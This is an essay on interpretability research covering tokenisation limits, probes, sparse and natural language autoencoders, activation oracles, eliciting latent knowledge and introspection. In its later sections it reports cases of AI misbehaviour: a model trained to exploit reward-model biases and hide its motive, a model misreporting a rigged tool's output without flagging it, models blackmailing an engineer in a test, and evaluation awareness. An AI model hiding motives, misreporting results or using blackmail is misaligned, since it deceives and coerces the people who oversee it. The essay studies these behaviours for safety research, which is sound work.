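A model that reasons in text has to choose one token at each step and drop the alternatives. Some researchers instead feed a vector back into the network. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu et al., 2025) shows how this can help a model determine whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets. One vector can represent all the places reached so far, and the next adds every place one street further on. A two-layer transformer then needs only as many steps as there are streets in the longest of the shortest routes between places. The best known method with written tokens needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of places, although a better one may exist. For 1,000 places, none more than 20 streets from any other, that means 20 vectors compared with roughly a million tokens.

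The gain is not general. Li, Svete and colleagues proved that a model can run textbook algorithms efficiently using vectors, but they got the same efficiency from written tokens by adding a recurrent layer, which carries a running state along the text. A fixed number of vectors still means a fixed number of passes, so the ceiling applies to vectors as well.

Vectors also have drawbacks. They carry small errors forward, as happened when orbit models read back their own continuous coordinates. Choosing a token removes such errors because it rounds the model's state to one of a fixed set of symbols. A single vector that represents many places at once can also become crowded, like the embedding of a person with 48 likes. People can read written steps directly but need a probe or some other tool to read a vector.

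### Letters hidden in tokens

The word "strawberry" may reach a model as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". Anyone with the list of tokens can recover the ten letters, but the model must have learned which letters each token contains, just as it must have learned the digits of a number that arrives as one token.

Models learn much of this. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The models had to answer immediately, and the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, but linear probes recovered the count from the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. The final layers shifted the output towards default answers, usually "1" for Qwen and Gemma.

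The probes had a simpler task than the models, because the researchers trained each probe for a single letter, while a model has to identify the letter from the question. Probe accuracy was also lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The models therefore failed to use some of the usable information, and some information did not reach the end of the prompt.

Uzan and Pinter note in *CHARBENCH* that studies disagree about how much tokens contribute to such errors. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, the models gave the right number of letters for 97.7% of single-token English words and 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, so the lower accuracy on them doesn't by itself show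 that tokens cause the errors.

Random strings of the same lengths as the English words provide better evidence. Across the benchmark's tasks, English and random text differed clearly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random text was easier in 23 of them. If familiarity were what mattered, the random strings should have been harder. Tokenisers cut them into smaller pieces, about 1.9 letters per token compared with 3.2 for English, so each token hides less of the spelling.

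Writing a word out as "s, t, r, a, w" and so on gives every letter its own token. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, found that models trained to reason in writing do this without being told to, and that it works well but costs a lot of text:

| Exact answers | DeepSeek-V3 (direct) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4 (direct) | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a text from keystrokes, including deletions | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
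| Convert DNA, RNA and protein codes | 77% | 85% | 32% | 97% |
| Write and read Morse and Caesar ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% |
| Average tokens written per cipher task | 814 | 14,971 | 554 | 10,103 |

GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in much more than its written reasoning, so comparing o4-mini at high and low reasoning effort better isolates the effect of that reasoning. Going from high to low effort cut o4-mini's score on the ciphers from 38% to 14%, and on restoring text with look-alike characters from 47% to 20%.

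The strawberry question no longer tests much. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models answered it correctly in November 2025, but that small changes, such as an extra "r" in the word, could still cause mistakes. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that Google's AI Overview still found P's in "Google".

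A model that can run code can count the r's more easily with a one-line program. The program receives the word as a string of characters and counts correctly every time, as long as the model passes on the word unchanged. If the user types "strawberrry" and the model silently corrects the spelling, the program will return three instead of four.

Programs help even more with long texts. Larni and colleagues asked models to extract the characters between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time, even with written reasoning. To find the characters by spelling out the text, a model would have to number about 2,000 characters in a typical English document, while a program can extract them with a single instruction.

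### What further training can change

*Fine-tuning*, or further training on chosen examples, changes both the format of a model's activations and the layers that use them. Whether it can fix a failure depends on what caused it.

The model should be able to count how often a letter appears in a word. It has to store how many of each letter every token contains, which for 100,000 tokens and 26 letters is 2.6 million small numbers, most of them zero. It then has to add a few of these numbers, and one pass has enough layers for that. Size and training help with the related task of giving a word's length. Larni and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models on this task without written reasoning and measured accuracy of 69.8% at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion.

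General training doesn't necessarily teach a model to count letters. Datta and colleagues tested models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and the models still scored only around 40%. Most had only replaced one set of stock answers with another. The researchers did not fine-tune any model on counting, so their results don't show whether that would work.

Fine-tuning can't make a model of fixed depth answer reliably without written steps when the list of rearrangements is long enough, but it can teach the model to write better steps. He, Fan and colleagues trained some of their small models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and these also dropped to chance without their written steps. On the mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning hurt models in the same way whether they had received correct or random rewards.

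Fine-tuning may also add an answer without improving the representation. A model trained on the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" can learn "three" without getting better at spelling. Similarly, training on a reversed fact can add a second association that also works in only one direction.

### Returning to the source and finding the format

Re-encoding can't restore what an encoder has dropped. If a search index keeps one vector for each contract, and the vectors don't record who signed, a model has to open the contract to find out. A tool that only computes, like the letter-counting program, can't recover the signer's name from the vector. That program worked for "strawberry" because the tokens still determined the spelling.

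Re-encoding also takes time, and doing more of it doesn't always help. Hou and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as models wrote more reasoning tokens. Larni and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 27B scored 95.2% at recognising palindromes without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

Finally, the system has to find a format that helps. A list of domino positions contains no colours and no hint that counting them would be useful. The theorems about written steps guarantee that a short enough chain exists for many problems, but a model could take longer to find it than the original search would have taken. Once somebody has found a good format, others can reuse it with little effort. A model that has read about the chessboard doesn't have to search at all, so a correct answer to the usual puzzle doesn't show whether the model can find a format for itself. The board with the isolated corner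 is a better test, because a model that only remembered the colouring would count thirty squares of each colour and might conclude that the dominoes fit.

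## Questions that researchers put to a model's activations

A person can't interpret a model's activations by looking at them, because each is a vector of several thousand numbers. A tool first has to convert the vector into another representation, such as a score, a list or a sentence. By the data processing inequality, this output can't contain more information about the model than the activation did, apart from information already built into the tool. The output's format also limits which questions the person can ask.

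### Scores, lists, sentences and answers

| Tool | What the researcher supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One question, with labelled examples | A score for that question |
| Sparse autoencoder | Only the activation | A few entries from a fixed list of features |
| Natural language autoencoder | Only the activation | A few lines of free text |
| Activation oracle | The activation and any question | An answer in words |

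A probe answers the question it was trained on and gives no hint of anything else. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no question. It approximates each activation as a sum

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the d's are directions learned in training, and all but a few of the weights a are zero. Training rewards only a good approximation from few directions, so the directions come without names. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the next step, in which a person or a model looks at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and writes a label for what they share. The label may describe something that merely tends to accompany the real feature. The list is also a limited vocabulary, and if training never gave a concept its own direction, the concept can't appear in the output.

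An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a system prompt that the oracle couldn't see, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to give the words just before or after the activation.

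They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. When a model hinted at a secret word without stating it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. In another test, the target model had learned facts about 100 invented people and then read only a person's name. Oracles for open models correctly identified details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time, although the models could answer such questions more than 80% of the time. The facts were in the weights, but reading a name probably doesn't bring all of them into the activations.

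Oracles also answer when they have little evidence. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that released oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and invented details when pressed. Many apparent successes came from *text inversion*, in which the oracle recovers the nearby text from the activation and paraphrases it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a partial remedy, sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports fine-tuned oracles that lost the ability to detect a concept even though it was still decodable from the activations.

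### From activation to text and back

A *natural language autoencoder* replaces the fixed list of features with English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It works in four steps:

1. Take an activation *h* from one layer of the target model, whose weights stay fixed.
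2. The *verbaliser*, a copy of the target model, receives *h* in place of a token's embedding and writes a short explanation *z*.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the layer *h* came from, receives only *z* and computes a vector ĥ.
4. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and earns more the closer ĥ comes to *h*.

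The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. Step 4 doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking about at the end of a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries. The score rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

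Explanations became more informative on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Researchers could also use the explanations to change the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house".

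In safety audits, the method revealed things that researchers had not thought to ask about. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations repeatedly included references to Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers searched for and found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to discover why another model behaved oddly. That model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on invented documents about the biases of *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder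 found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

In this contest, an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network produced terms for reward-model bias, but one for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Some newer oracles, such as the one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), avoid having to choose a layer by taking in activations from all of them.

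It's also unclear how much of the winning information came from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights also held information from the invented documents. This matters to someone asking what a particular activation contains, though it may not matter to an auditor. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflected the knowledge of the model writing them more than that of the model under study. There is some evidence the other way for natural language autoencoders. In *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, the verbaliser described activations from the same neutral text with and without an added concept. It named the concept 46% of the time when it had been added, and never otherwise.

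### Sentences that reconstruct well and are false

The explanations contain many errors. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme fit the text, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the autoencoders Anthropic released for four open models and found that the source text did not support 76–93% of their claims. One text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. This test might also count a correct claim about an unstated plan as unsupported, but that would not explain the invented names.

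More training doesn't fix this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

To see why, suppose a verbaliser writes "dog" wherever it would have written "cat" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before doing anything else. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general case. For any reversible relabelling σ of texts,

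AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

where AR is the original reconstructor. Every reconstruction score stays the same, although a person now reads different claims. Anderson used the same kind of translation to build two mental formats with identical behaviour. An explanation has two readers, and training tests only whether the reconstructor can use it.

Real autoencoders can reconstruct activations well from mostly false sentences, even without a secret code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes one trained on Qwen2.5-7B after a first stage in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries of each text. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal version, although 99.3% of its claims were wrong. Claude's false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a few correct details like this may be enough for decent reconstruction. False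 details can also help if they vary regularly with the true ones.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in a released autoencoder's explanations. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims clearly affected the reconstruction, though the test probably misses some that matter. Many of the specific facts were largely absent from the activation, so no verbaliser could have recovered them reliably. In artificial settings where Dingeto knew the exact content, pairs trained in the standard way developed private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely reduced the score.

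Training can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability, and the verbaliser correctly says it is horizontal. Right and left average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess stays at zero and the verbaliser gets no reward. Lek and colleagues instead had the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, knowing that the activation is horizontal lets the reconstructor infer that the original pointed right. This version kept most of the gain in useful information, while unsupported claims increased less.

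Denamganaï's experiments measured how much a reader can do with the existing explanations of activations. An AI judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from similar accounts with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% is the judge's score with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect score, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the explanations, and 92–100% when it read the conversation. This comparison puts the explanations at a disadvantage, since a single activation can't hold a whole conversation. A more informative experiment tested whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation doesn't settle. A linear probe detected this in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

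Questions about causes seem to be a general weakness of these tools. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected examples of odd model behaviour and tested which edits changed it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts when two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles than it did by reading the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's explanations stated the link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

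### Simple features take up most of the variance

Reconstruction scores, like many other methods, treat the parts of an activation that vary most as the most important, which can be badly misleading. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about strings of bits. One answer was a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network got both right on every new test input, and its last step for both was a linear classification of the final internal layer. Yet the linear answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the nonlinear one for about 5%.

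Plotting the directions of greatest variance shows clear clusters for the easy question and almost no trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks are misleading in the same way. A network that learned both tasks looked very similar to one that learned only the easy task, and very different from one that learned only the hard task. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones.

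Easy features account for more of the variance in a network's activations than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap. The other reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature such as exclusive-or in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image networks.

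So a natural language autoencoder can score well even when its explanations omit something important. The one for Opus 4.6 leaves about 39% of the variance unexplained, whereas the words that the Jacobian lens detects in Sonnet 4.5 never accounted for more than 10%. An explanation could omit all of those words and still score almost as well. Similarly, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations better doesn't necessarily reproduce a model's behaviour better.

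### The diamond in the vault

Every tool so far needs some check on its answers, and the hardest questions are those whose answers people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed this problem with a story about a diamond in an automated vault. A *predictor* learns to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner searches for actions that will leave the diamond on the screen. Some of those plans might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. People who watch the video wouldn't notice, but the predictor may represent that the picture is there, since it has to forecast the video.

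Suppose they train a *reporter* to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state. Two reporters would do equally well on every case that people can judge. *Core assumptions of ELK* calls them the direct translator and the human simulator:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond visibly stolen | No | No |
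| Diamond stolen, picture in front of the camera | No | Yes |

More examples of the first two kinds can't separate them. Adding examples of the third kind would make training favour the simulator if people labelled them by watching the video, because they would write "yes".

Among other things, a faithful translation requires the predictor's state to differ between a safe diamond and a stolen one. This holds by assumption in the story, but training on video guarantees it only where the theft would change some later image. A predictor could be in the same state for a perfect fake as for the real diamond, just as a value-equivalent model can ignore wet floors.

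The human concept must also correspond to something the reporter can compute from the state. "The diamond is in the vault" relies on the concept of a lasting object with a location. A predictor that tracks patterns of light might lack this concept, much as the orbit model predicted positions without forces. If so, the reporter has to build the concept from parts, and people can't easily check whether it did.

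Finally, training must find the translator before the simulator. This would be easier if the model represented the diamond's location as a single direction, because simulating a person's judgement would probably take more computation. But reporting what the camera shows fits the training cases equally well, and a model trained on video surely represents that prominently. If simple, prominent features also account for most of the variance, an ordinary probe is likely to find what the camera shows instead of the diamond's location.

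In a talk that Gerlach listed under the title *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that we could get much of the way towards using powerful AI safely by extracting knowledge only where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it. Most tests up to 2026 cover these easier cases. Researchers had planted the secret words and the reward-model biases, so they knew the answers and had words for them. Success on such tests doesn't show that a tool can translate an unfamiliar concept. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise, including methods that generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. None performed reliably on all three of their realistic challenges.

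One could instead train the model to use a readable format. Dingeto added small linear readers to a model during training and rewarded the model for keeping chosen content available to them. In a language model with 160 million parameters, a fresh probe then ranked a true claim about that content above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When an adversary rewrote explanations to manipulate the reconstruction score, the probe was still right 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 51%, or chance. But this method requires correct labels for the chosen content, which the vault's owners lack.

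### Asking the model itself

The model is another possible reporter, and it has access to all its own layers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four conditions for calling a self-report introspective:

- It is accurate.
- It would change if the internal state changed.
- That influence runs inside the network, not through text the model has already written.
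- The model has registered the state as a state of its own, instead of merely blurting out a word that the state makes likely.

To test the second condition, Lindsey added a vector for a known concept to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. When the vector represented text in capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. Without a vector, it reported nothing unusual. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The yes-or-no question matters for the fourth condition because a vector for "shouting" makes that word more likely but doesn't directly make "yes" more likely. Lindsey counts this as only indirect evidence.

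In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also added a vector for bread to the activations before that word, the model said it was intended. The model's reply apparently depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

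These reports remain unreliable, and even a correct one may include invented details. Later experiments suggest that some self-knowledge can be trained. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new kinds of prompts and on questions about whether a hint had changed their answer. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. A model could make such predictions from general knowledge of how models behave, and the researchers don't claim that the models introspect.

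### Does the model believe its own answer?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

"Did it believe its answer?" could mean either "Had the model worked out that 491 was the right total?" or "Did it think the tool had returned 491?" A method for reading activations can help only after the researcher has chosen between these meanings and decided what each belief would lead the model to do. For instance, a model that knows it is contradicting the tool should be more likely to admit the conflict when asked or to run the code again.

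What researchers find also depends on which tokens they examine. Explanations from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance and returned to that result. References to deception and to something being incorrect appeared only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer, so sampling other tokens would have missed them. Sampling missed signs in the same way in a test where some models threaten an engineer with blackmail. Explanations at 50 random tokens showed suspicion of being tested less often than the model's own writing did.

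An oracle's answer must depend on the activation and not on how the question is worded. It should change, for example, when the activations come from a run in which the tool worked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks its oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed in case the oracle favours the last one. This precaution is needed, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

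In most data, the true answer, the answer the model believes and the answer a person would accept are the same, so a probe meant to detect the model's beliefs could learn to detect any of the three. To separate them, the probe's training examples have to include sincere mistakes by the model, falsehoods it wrote on instruction, and errors that people would miss. The last group is the hardest to collect because, as in the vault example, the people labelling the data would miss those errors too.

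Finally, the state has to function as a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user request for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations and steered with the difference, it gave more odd numbers. They took this as evidence of an underlying belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that an encoded instruction, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to the same steering in the same direction. Explanations also indicated evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld argue that a state that registers the format of benchmark problems would produce that difference too. To tell a belief from these alternatives, one has to change the state and check several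 consequences that only a belief would have.

For the sum, a separate method that traces causes through the network confirmed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 before it saw the tool's result, and that this earlier answer outweighed the tool's 492. This is good evidence that the model had computed 491 itself. The evidence that it knew it was misreporting the tool is a few phrases from the verbaliser. The researchers read these as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.
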